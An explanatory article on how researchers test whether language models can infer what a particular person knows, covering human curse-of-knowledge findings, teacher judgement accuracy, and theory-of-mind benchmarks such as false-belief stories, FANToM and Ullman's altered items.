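# Whether language models can infer what a particular person already knows

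## What it means to know what another person knows, and how to test it

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain things. An explanation that suits one reader bores or baffles another, so to explain well, a model needs some estimate of what its reader already knows. Computer scientists call this estimate a *user model*, whether the system states it explicitly or only reflects it in its answers. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science have used quite different tests to measure how well language models form a user model of a particular person, as opposed to people in general.

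Suppose a bookkeeper who looks after a small shop's website sees a browser warning that the site's security certificate is invalid, and asks a chatbot what that means. If the reply starts with what a browser is and why encryption is used, she will skim it and may miss the sentence she needed, but if it starts with root authorities and intermediate certificates, she won't be able to follow it. The right starting point depends on what she already knows and believes. If she knows that the padlock in the address bar means an encrypted connection, has never heard that certificates expire, and thinks the padlock also means that whoever runs the site is honest, a good reply skips encryption, explains expiry, and corrects her belief about the padlock. She didn't ask about the padlock, but without that correction she will take the warning to mean that the shop is dishonest.

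### Three grains of knowledge

A person's *knowledge state* is what she knows, does not know and wrongly believes about a subject at a given time. The definition includes wrong beliefs because they can be harder to correct than gaps. One sentence would fill the gap in the bookkeeper's knowledge about expiry. Her belief about the padlock is a *misconception*, a stable wrong belief that produces predictable errors, and she may well keep it after reading new information. The definition specifies a time because her knowledge state changes as soon as she reads the reply.

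Researchers who ask whether a model knows what its user knows may mean one of three things. The first is exposure to a given fact, such as whether anyone has ever told a bookkeeper that website certificates expire. The second is expertise in a field, usually expressed as a level (beginner, intermediate, expert) or a number from 1 to 5. The third is the user's answer to a particular question, such as whether the bookkeeper would say yes or no to "Does the browser's padlock show that a shop is honest?"

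What a person has read, their level of expertise, and which questions they can answer often don't match. People forget things they have read. A specialist in web security may not know a detail that a hobbyist read about last week. A complete beginner who guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options has a one in four chance of being right. A model's success at inferring one of these is therefore weak evidence that it can infer the others. For example, a model could place people correctly on a five-point scale of expertise and still be unable to predict which questions each of them would get wrong. Explaining something well requires both, because the level of expertise guides the vocabulary, while the particular gaps and errors determine what the explanation has to contain.

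Estimates of what a person knows can also be about the individual, a group she belongs to, or people in general. A model that reads "I'm a bookkeeper" and infers that the writer knows little about cryptography is relying on what it expects of bookkeepers. If it expects her to misread the padlock because most people do, it is relying on what it expects of the typical person. Both inferences may be right, and they are the ones to make when nothing else is known about her. An inference about the individual has to use something that sets her apart from other bookkeepers, such as her correct use of the phrase "certificate authority" in passing. One can test whether a model does this by giving it writing samples from two bookkeepers who know different things and checking whether its estimates differ in the right direction or only reflect what it expects of bookkeepers.

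### What to check an estimate against

We can't directly observe what a person knows, so every study checks the estimate against a proxy, called the *reference measure*. The choice of proxy affects how much we can conclude from a good score.

The most obvious way to find out what someone knows is to test her. The researcher gives the bookkeeper ten questions on web security and compares her answers with the model's predictions. Tests give concrete results that are hard to dispute, but they cover only what the examiner thought to ask. Luck also affects the answers, because someone can guess right or slip on something she knows. This limits how accurate any judge's predictions can be. Suppose a judge is certain, correctly, that a person knows nothing about any of the forty four-option questions on a test. The judge predicts forty wrong answers, but the person guesses and gets about ten right.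 The judge therefore scores about 75 per cent despite being completely right about what she knows.

An easier method is to ask people to rate their own knowledge. A single rating can cover a whole field, and a researcher can collect thousands of them, but people are unreliable judges of their own expertise. If a model's estimates match these ratings, the model may have learned how people describe themselves, which is related to what they know but not the same.

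Researchers can also measure success on a task, such as whether the bookkeeper renewed the certificate after reading the reply. This measure comes closest to what people want from an explanation, but it is the least direct evidence of what she knows. She might have succeeded by clicking around until something worked, or failed because the hosting company's renewal page was down.

Tests built on stories avoid all of these problems. The author decides that Anna was out of the room and does not know where the keys are, so there is no noise in the correct answer. But Anna is fictional, and her knowledge consists only of what follows from the text. A good score on story tests therefore does not show whether a model could do the same for a real person, who forgets, half-remembers and guesses.

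### The guess that looks at nobody

Suppose a class answers 100 questions in all and gets 66 of them right. A program that always predicts "correct" scores 66 per cent without using any information about individual pupils. A *no-information guess* is the score reached this way, by predicting the same answer for everyone, or by predicting each question's average result. A model that also scores 66 per cent on the same data has not shown that it can infer what a particular pupil knows.

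The version that uses each question's average is harder to beat, and studies that leave it out can mislead badly. Suppose the 100 answers come from 20 pupils who each took the same five questions, and the numbers of correct answers per question are 19, 17, 14, 10 and 6, which again makes 66. This version predicts "correct" for everyone on the three easiest questions, "incorrect" for everyone on the hardest, and either one on the question that split the class evenly. Its predictions are right 19, 17, 14, 10 and 14 times, for a score of 74 per cent. A model that scored 72 per cent would seem to have clearly beaten the 66 per cent guess, but it could do that with only reasonably good estimates of which questions are hard. A score begins to suggest knowledge about the pupils only when it is above 74 per cent, and with only 100 answers, a point or two above that could still be luck.

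Three metrics recur in this field. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are right. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, with every answer weighted equally. An answer's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that answer that were right) and recall (the share of its real cases that were predicted correctly). *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the estimated number and the true one, so lower is better.

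Macro-F1 is used largely because it gives a low score to a program that always predicts the most common outcome. In the class above, always predicting "correct" earns an F1 of about 0.80 for the correct answers and zero for the incorrect ones, because it catches none of them. The average is about 0.40. Predicting by coin flip gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and a macro-F1 of about 0.49, so a reader who compares a score of 0.49 only with 0.40 will overrate it. The no-information guess used for comparison therefore has to suit the metric. Mean absolute error can also make an uninformed guess look good. If five people stand at levels 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of expertise, a program that answers "3" every time is off by only 0.4 of a level on average, though it does nothing to tell them apart.

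### How people judge what others know

It helps to know how well people judge what others know, because a language model could beat the no-information guess and still do poorly compared with a competent person, or make many errors and still do as well as one.

In a 1999 review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson gave an influential account of how people estimate what someone else knows. He proposed that a person starts with a model of her own knowledge, because that is what she has available. She then removes whatever she has reason to think is unusual, such as her professional training or the plot of a film that only she has seen, which leaves a default model of what a random other person knows. She adjusts this model for anything she knows about the particular listener, such as that he is a doctor or grew up in Lisbon, and keeps adjusting it as they talk, for example when he looks puzzled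 or finishes her sentence. These adjustments tend to be too small, so her estimate stays too close to her own knowledge.

The resulting error is commonly called the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, traces the term to a 1989 paper by Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber, who found that trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

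The most famous demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's, from her 1990 doctoral work in psychology at Stanford. Newton gave participants called tappers a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each tapper picked a song and knocked out its rhythm on a table, and a listener tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers performed 120 songs and the listeners identified three of them, or 2.5 per cent. The tappers had expected about half, according to another summary, also titled *Tappers and Listeners*. The usual explanation is that a tapper cannot help hearing the melody in her head while she taps, and cannot imagine the knocking without it. By the standard of the last few paragraphs, tappers who ignored their own impressions and predicted failure for every song would have been right 117 times out of 120.

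*The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) studied people with real expertise, whereas Newton's tappers had merely recognised a tune. In the first of its two studies, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would need for a complex task. The second manipulated expertise experimentally, which rules out the possibility that people who become experts are simply bad at imagining beginners. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions, underestimating the time novices would need, and techniques meant to correct the underestimate did not help them much. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate expertise may be the best judges of novices. That makes sense on Nickerson's account if they know enough to understand the task and are still close enough to their own first attempts to have a better starting point than experts.

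Tullis and Feder (2023) offer a more specific diagnosis in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*. Participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated each time what percentage of novices would know the answer. The study measured the estimates' *calibration*, whether their overall level was right, and their *resolution*, whether they were higher for questions that more people knew. Learning the answers made people worse at judging what others knew, which Tullis and Feder attributed to a lack of informative cues. For example, before I learn the capital of Burkina Faso, my inability to answer is decent evidence that the question is hard. Once I know it, the answer might come to mind as quickly as "Paris" does, and I would lose that evidence. The same worry applies to language models, which can answer almost any trivia question.

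The size of the curse of knowledge is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) that adults' own knowledge of how an event turned out can distort their judgement of what someone else believes about it. They used a *false-belief task*, a story in which a character misses a change and so believes something that is no longer true. Adults normally find such stories very easy, and the bias appeared only because the measure was sensitive enough. Later replications with larger samples found an effect less than half as large, according to the encyclopaedia article *Curse of knowledge*. So adults show only a slight bias in a simple story with plain facts, whereas Newton's tappers were off by a factor of twenty. Neither figure should be taken as the general size of the human bias, which depends on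 how vividly people's own knowledge comes to mind and how much there is to correct its influence.

### Teachers and tutors

Apart from the story task, all of these experiments concern people in general, such as what share of listeners will succeed or how long a novice will take. In Nickerson's terms, they test the default picture of a random other, but not the further step to a particular listener or novice, which is what matters for the bookkeeper. The richest evidence on that step comes from schools, where teachers judge pupils they know by name and the pupils then take a test.

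In 2012 Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller published a meta-analysis, pooling earlier studies of how closely teachers' judgements agree with pupils' test results. They summarise it in a chapter of *Teachers' Professional Development* (Krolak-Schwerdt, Glock and Böhmer, 2014). Across 75 field studies the average correlation was .63, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking and spacing. Individual studies ranged from −.03 to .84. Squaring .63 shows that judgements and test results share about 40 per cent of their variation, which leaves about 60 per cent unexplained. The chapter puts the unexplained part at more than two thirds, which does not follow from .63 but would fit the median of .53 that Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (2024) cites from the same meta-analysis.

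Kaufmann thinks that earlier reviews underestimated teachers' accuracy, because errors in achievement tests lower the correlation between teachers' judgments and test scores even when the teacher is right. When she reanalysed Hoge and Coladarci's older review of 16 studies, the average correlation rose from .65 to .74 or .80, depending on the correction. Her point about teachers is fair, but the raw figure is usually the one to use when comparing them with language models, unless someone has also corrected the model's score for test error.

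Judgements can also correlate highly with actual scores and still be badly wrong. If five pupils score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and their teacher predicts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is 20 points too high. A colleague who had never met the class and predicted 60 for every pupil would be off by only 12 points on average. Teachers do err in this direction. Südkamp and her co-authors cite a study by Bates and Nettelbeck in which teachers predicted the reading scores of children between six and eight. The teachers generally expected too much, and they most overestimated the weakest readers, who are also the children most harmed by an explanation pitched too high.

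Teachers may also get some judgments right by relying on a pupil's group rather than on what they know about the pupil. The chapter reviews many studies, with mixed results, on whether teachers' expectations follow a pupil's ethnicity or family income. Bennett and colleagues found that teachers who saw a pupil as badly behaved also saw him as academically weak, regardless of his actual skills. If such traits correlate with test results in a given school, a teacher's judgments can correlate with those results even if the teacher has noticed nothing about what a particular pupil knows. Relying on these traits makes judgments less accurate in schools where they don't correlate with results.

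In the meta-analysis, teachers' judgments were reliably more accurate when they knew beforehand what the test contained, and when the question they answered matched the test, as when they rated reading comprehension and the pupils took a reading comprehension test. Both conditions also matter when interpreting experiments with models. If a researcher asks a model for someone's "level of expertise" and checks the answer against a quiz the model never saw, the model is in the position of a teacher who doesn't know what the test contains, and we should expect lower accuracy for that reason alone.

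Studies disagree about whether teachers are better at judging a pupil's general level or single questions. Artelt and Rausch found that global judgements of a domain were more accurate than judgements about particular tasks. Hoge and Coladarci had found roughly the opposite, with a median correlation between judgement and achievement of .61 for overall ratings and .70 where teachers went through a test item by item. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found that specificity made no difference. The way accuracy is scored may explain part of the disagreement. If researchers add up a teacher's predictions over thirty questions and compare totals, mistakes on single questions can cancel out, so a teacher can predict the total well while often being wrong about which questions the pupil will miss.

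Individual teachers can be far from the .63 figure. Lorenz and Artelt studied 127 teachers and found that the correlations varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of .30 for reading and .39 for mathematics. Some teachers judged their classes very accurately and others with little accuracy. Experience does not seem to explain the difference. Impara and Plake expected veteran science teachers to be better at predicting how pupils would do on the items of a science test, but found no relation with years of teaching. Nobody has yet identified what makes some teachers better judges than others.

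Private tutors can misjudge what a student knows, even though they work with one student and hear every answer, while a teacher has thirty pupils to keep track of. *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) raised doubts about how much better tutors do. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) studied the question at greater length, comparing what tutors thought their students understood with what the students did understand. The tutors could judge fairly well how much of the correct account a student had learned, though they tended to overestimate it. They missed students' false beliefs and the flawed but coherent picture that a student might have built of how the whole thing worked. Nückles, Renkl and their co-authors later applied the same method to 22 tutor-student pairs to see whether the tutor's knowledge of the subject and beliefs about learning make a difference.

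Such a tutor would probably notice that the bookkeeper had never heard of expiry dates but miss her false belief about the padlock. The finding also shows a limit of the usual scoring, which marks answers only as right or wrong and so doesn't distinguish a student who has no idea from one who holds a firm wrong idea. A human or machine judge could predict which questions a person will get wrong and still miss the misconceptions that Chi's tutors missed. To test whether the judge can tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask it *which* wrong answer the person will give.

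Matthias Nückles, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl (2005) tested whether computer experts give laypeople better written advice online, as a helpdesk does, when they are told how much the layperson knows. With this information, the experts' advice was more effective and the exchange more efficient. The experts adjusted their advice to the particular person rather than making it generally easier to understand, so the information did more than remind them that they were writing for laypeople. These experts could therefore fit an explanation to a reader once they knew how much the reader understood, and lacking that information was a good part of what had held them back.

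## Story tests of who knows what

In the helpdesk study by Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, computer experts gave better advice when told what the layperson knew. Story tests put a language model in a similar position. Each story describes what the characters saw and heard, and the model must infer who knows what. To pass, it needs *theory of mind* (the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to reason from them), or at least something that produces the same answers.

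### The false-belief task and its relatives

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that someone else can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back for it, and the child being tested has to say where she will look.

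Sally saw the marble go into the basket but did not see Anne move it, so she believes it is still there and will look in the basket. A solver that ignores Sally's belief and uses the marble's real location will answer "the box", as young children do. Children develop a theory of mind between the ages of four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

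If Sally missed the move in every story, a program could get full marks by always naming the first hiding place. A good test therefore includes true-belief stories, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box. When half the stories are of this kind, always naming the first place scores 50 per cent, as does always naming the last, so 50 per cent is the score for a no-information guess on this task.

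In the "unexpected contents" version, the character is misled by a label rather than by missing an event. She finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that holds popcorn, and since she can't see inside, she believes the label. Researchers also ask about beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Sally looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally will now look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket. A question about what Anne expects is *second-order*, and answering it requires separating what Sally saw from what Anne thinks Sally saw.

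Conversations are closer to what a chatbot deals with. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built on 256 conversations that people join and leave partway through. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The model reads the conversation and then answers questions that depend on who was there for that part: what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who in the group could name the breed, and whether David knows it. The right answer about Kailey is that she doesn't know, so FANToM tests for gaps in knowledge rather than wrong beliefs like Sally's.

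Kim and colleagues chose conversations because written stories often give the answer away, for instance by stating that Carlos did not see something and so does not know it. They also made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that only matches words will do badly.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) was an early, careful test of GPT-3, then one of the leading models. It used twelve new stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. The versions differ in whether Sean watches her or is out of the room, whether the text names the box or the basket first, and whether the last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every version mentions each place twice,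 so counting mentions doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word.

GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the right place 74.5 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent that a fixed answer would score. People scored 82.7 per cent, but that figure covers only 613 of the 1,156 participants, because 513 of the others had failed to say correctly where the object was at the start and at the end. If one drops only the answers that named neither place, people score 73.1 per cent, slightly less than GPT-3. Trott and colleagues prefer the stricter figure because most of the wrong answers to those questions gave neither location, which suggests that those participants weren't reading. I think they are right, but the eight-point gap is then between GPT-3 and attentive readers, not people at large.

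Michal Kosinski's study, first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in 2024, drew far more attention. He tested eleven models on stories about moved objects and mislabelled containers, and compared their scores with earlier results from children. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the forty tasks from scratch so that the models could not have memorised them.

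For *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on false-belief stories during 2023. All three models performed at ceiling, as did the human participants, so the plain task no longer separated models from people. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that the published test items were probably in GPT-4's training data. This is less of a concern for the false-belief task, because Strachan and colleagues also wrote new stories with the same logic, and scores on those were nearly perfect too.

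The *faux pas* test bears more directly on judging what someone knows. In each story, a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, as it is for every story in the set. LLaMA2-70B got full marks in all but one run and outscored the human participants. GPT-4 scored lower than the participants, mostly because it answered that the story did not give enough information to tell.

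Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They also wrote neutral versions of the stories and versions in which the speaker's remark implied that she did know. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral stories from those that implied knowledge, so its excellent score on the original test, where the correct answer was always "no", probably came from a bias towards answering that people don't know things.

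FANToM was much harder for the models of 2023. Kim and colleagues measured how often a model correctly answered every type of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did this 26.6 per cent of the time in June and 14.8 per cent in October, compared with 87.5 per cent for computer science students who worked through 32 sets. Yet GPT-4 scored around 90 on single yes-or-no questions about whether a given character knew a given fact. It could often answer a question about Kailey correctly in one format and then contradict itself in another.

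When Kim and colleagues asked for a list of everyone who knew something, the models more often included people who had missed it than left out people who had heard it. The curse of knowledge biases people in the same direction. Strachan and colleagues suggest that false-belief stories may be easier for a model than for a person because a model has no viewpoint of its own to suppress. But a model that answers questions about Kailey has the golden retriever in its input, and the FANToM errors suggest that information in the input can affect its account of what she knows.

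### Where models stand in 2026

Leading models now often pass short Sally-Anne story tests, and several older benchmarks are close to saturated, as Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. Models score so near the top that these benchmarks barely distinguish between them. In recent studies, researchers have therefore investigated where the ability comes from or made the task harder.

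*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used the 192 passages from the GPT-3 study to test 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. A model counted as sensitive to a character's knowledge if it reliably gave the new location a higher probability when the character had watched the move than when the character had not. Only 14 of the 41 models (34 per cent) met this criterion. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent, the same as GPT-3.

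Larger models were clearly more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and extra training to follow instructions had no reliable effect of their own. The relation between size and accuracy was loose, though, as a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did best, ahead of another OLMo 2 model more than twice its size. All seven larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 per cent.

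The researchers tested 41 models to find out how much of the human ability might come from exposure to language alone. A model that has learned mainly by predicting words gives a rough measure of what can be learned from the statistics of words. For every model, whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict people's answers after the analysis accounted for the model's probabilities. The best model explained about 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

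Word statistics did account for a subtler effect. Both people and models were more inclined to name the old, wrong location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers tend to use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for models. The effect of whether John had seen the book being moved was much larger in people than in any model.

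The study shows that learning from text can make a model somewhat sensitive to what a character knows, though models of the size tested are less sensitive than attentive readers. It provides little evidence about the best chatbots of 2026, because the sample left out the leading closed models and the procedure measured next-word predictions without letting the models reason first.

Sally's story also makes one step of the inference very easy, because if she sees the marble move, she believes it has moved. Real people don't always change their beliefs when they see something relevant. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a character has enough evidence to change her mind. For example, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should revise that belief if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only sees a carton of almond milk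 nearby. MiniMax-M2.5 did best of the 18 models at judging whether a belief should change, scoring 86.1 per cent. Kimi-K2-Thinking did best at identifying what the character believes afterwards, scoring 75.4 per cent. Three computer science students averaged about 94 per cent on both.

The models often concluded that a character's belief had changed when the evidence was noticeable but weak. How much evidence is enough is partly a convention here, since a carton on the counter surely ought to make Noor a little less confident, and the benchmark's "no change" label allows for that. The error still matters for explanation, because a model that made it with a real reader would assume she had absorbed a point just because it had appeared in front of her.

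In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) looked at what a correct answer may hide. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet also infer that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, which he has no reason to believe. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

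OmniToM requires a model to write out the beliefs of every character in a story, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In a separate stage, the model labels each belief on a reference list, for example as true or false, stated or implied, and private, shared or public. The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 labelled statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at writing out the beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 per cent, and models were better at extracting facts about the story's world than at assigning beliefs to particular characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at labelling, with 86 per cent overall. However, the ten models scored only between 56 and 75 per cent on the label for who has access to the information, which is the label closest to the question of what a particular person knows.

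Models that listed characters' beliefs well did not always answer questions well, and vice versa. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found that some models answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while she was away.

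The F1 scores are less reliable than the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which statements matched them. In a trial on 21 stories, Claude had scored 72.9 per cent against human annotations. When Llama 3.3 judged the matches instead of GPT-5, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the ranking stayed much the same. So Gemini's score of 61.6 per cent doesn't mean that it missed nearly two-fifths of what the characters believed.

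### Handing the events to a program

A model that gets a long story wrong may have misread an event, lost track of who was where, or drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Yi and colleagues built the PDDL-MIND system to tell these errors apart. Its name comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for specifying what must be true before an action can happen and what changes afterwards.

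The language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling someone something. An ordinary program then carries out the actions in order, skips any that are impossible, and updates a record of where everything is and what each character has seen and heard. In Kailey's case, the program would record that everyone in the room at that moment heard the remark about the golden retriever, and that Kailey, who wasn't there, did not. Finally, the language model answers the question using this record.

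Yi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people moving around a household, and MuMa-ToM, which has several characters who act and talk. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o scored 61.4 per cent when it reasoned step by step from the original material, 77.4 when the events were in formal notation without a checked record, and 88.3 when the record was added. People scored 82.5. On MuMa-ToM the corresponding scores were 41.8, 79.6 and 88.8, and people scored 93.5. The same language model answered the questions throughout, so most of its original errors must have come from reading the events and keeping track of them. Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly test parsing and record-keeping, and test reasoning about beliefs only to a small extent.

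The breakdown by question type on MMToM-QA supports them. Without help, GPT-4o answered 85.3 per cent of the belief questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3 per cent. The large gains came on questions about what a character was trying to find. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. They estimate that such errors occur on about 8 per cent of all questions. In one case, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the model infers that she was looking for chips.

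The FANToM results fit Yi and colleagues' conclusion less well. On questions about who had access to a piece of information, the record raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 27.1 to 73.2 per cent. But the record already lists who heard what, and in these stories knowing something mostly means having heard it. Yi and colleagues treat keeping track of this as record-keeping, but it could also count as part of theory of mind, and the experiment can't settle which description is better. The remaining gap between models and people is also larger than their table suggests. They compare an average of 80.0 per cent over single questions with a human figure of 87.5, which in Kim and colleagues' results is the share of whole sets of questions that people got entirely right.

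### From a character to a real reader

Kailey, like any character, knows only what follows from the text, whereas a real Kailey might have seen a photograph of the dog last week. Suppose a researcher wrote a story about the bookkeeper. A web designer tells her that the padlock means an encrypted connection, but she leaves to take a phone call before he gets to expiry dates. A model that can pass the Sally-Anne task should easily conclude that she hasn't learned about expiry. The actual bookkeeper sends two lines about a browser warning, and the model has no record of her past conversations about websites. It has to estimate what she knows from her job, her wording and what she chose to ask. If it treated her message as a complete story, it would conclude that she knows only what she has mentioned, and start by explaining what a browser is.

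GPT-4 replied that the story didn't settle whether Lisa knew about the curtains. The scoring key counted this as an error, but with a real person that answer is often correct and is a reason to ask what they know.

Critics also argue that a model can get many of these stories right without representing anyone's mind, and Tomer Ullman's 2023 tests with slightly altered stories gave that view some support. Partly for this reason, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games instead in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people. The SimpleToM benchmark measures the gap between identifying what someone believes and predicting what they will do because of it.

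Still, judging what a real reader knows requires tracking who has had access to which information, though that is far from sufficient. Like Kailey, a colleague who joins an email thread on Thursday has missed what was written before then. In a long chat, a model needs to distinguish between what it has explained to the user, what she has told it, and what it has read in a file she never opened. If it assumes Kailey knows the breed because the breed appears in its input, it may make the same mistake with the bookkeeper and write as though she too had read the hosting company's technical manual.

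## What happens when the story tests are slightly changed

If the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" in the unexpected-contents story is made of clear plastic, Sam can see the popcorn, so the right answer changes from chocolate to popcorn. A solver that works out what Sam can see will change its answer, while one that only recognises the story will repeat the usual ending. To tell these solvers apart, researchers write *altered items*, which are test items with a small change that should either alter the right answer or leave it the same.

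*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses alterations that, unlike the clear bag, should not change the answer of a solver that follows the reasoning. One adds uninformative context to a task about a robot that has to carry a block to one of two places.

When an alteration should change the answer, the character usually ends up knowing the truth. A program that always names the real contents or location would get nearly all of these items right, so a high score on them means little unless the same model also passes the originals. A very low score is easier to interpret, because guessing between popcorn and chocolate would score about 50 per cent. A model that picks one of the two and is wrong every time must be repeating the original story's answer.

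### Ullman's eight alterations

Soon after Kosinski first circulated his results, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) retested GPT-3.5 on two of the stories it had passed, changing each in four ways. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and John comes back. Ullman measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to continue a phrase such as "She believes that the bag is full of" with each possible answer.

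| Item | What Ullman changed | Right answer | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | 98% |
| 1C | A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| 2A | Both containers are transparent | The box | 94% |
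| 2B | The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around the room | The box | 97% |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | The box | 97% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | 99% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the old answer all eight times. Item 1C is slightly more demanding than the others because Sam has two sources that disagree. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) explains that the friend's word overrides the label because it is more credible. Item 2D is perhaps the most telling because the cat's movements stay the same and only the person being asked about changes. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look there. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned a pattern from repeated exposure to Sally-Anne stories, in which people look where the object isn't, and that it applied this pattern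 to everyone in the room.

Item 1B is a less clear-cut test. Sam can't read the label or see inside, so she has no reason to expect popcorn or chocolate, and the best answer is that she doesn't know. Ullman requires only that the model not say chocolate.

The failures also depended on the exact prompt Ullman used. When the clear-bag story continued by saying that Sam was delighted with her find, and GPT-3.5 had to fill in what she loves eating, it correctly gave popcorn a higher probability than chocolate, 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure on this prompt, which Ullman traced to an accidental double space before one sentence. With the extra space, the model gave chocolate 53 per cent and popcorn 39.

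### Clever Hans

Eight items can show that a model fails, but not how often. For *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues assembled 183 questions about 40 stories, including Kosinski's originals, true-belief versions and new items built on Ullman's alterations. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner.

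GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the ordinary moved-object stories. It scored 83.3 per cent when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8 per cent when the question was about the other person. It scored zero when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on them instead of in them. Some of its wrong answers may have been replies such as "both" or "none of the above", which Shapira and colleagues mention as a problem with the more verbose models.

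An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7 per cent on the transparent containers and 71.4 per cent on the change from "in" to "on". It was weaker on the ordinary false-belief stories, so its higher scores here may only reflect a tendency to name the object's real location, which is the right answer in both alterations. The lower scores of later models therefore don't necessarily mean that models got worse at reasoning about what people can see.

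Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-4 kept giving the old answer. Writers seldom report that someone saw what was in plain view and believed it, so a model trained on their writing will tend to predict a more surprising ending. Developers also train chatbots to be cooperative, which may lead the models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character can't read.

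### One sentence at a time

Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the exact step where the models went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each version of each story twenty times. GPT-4 chose ice cream, or the equivalent answer in the other stories, only 20 per cent of the time.

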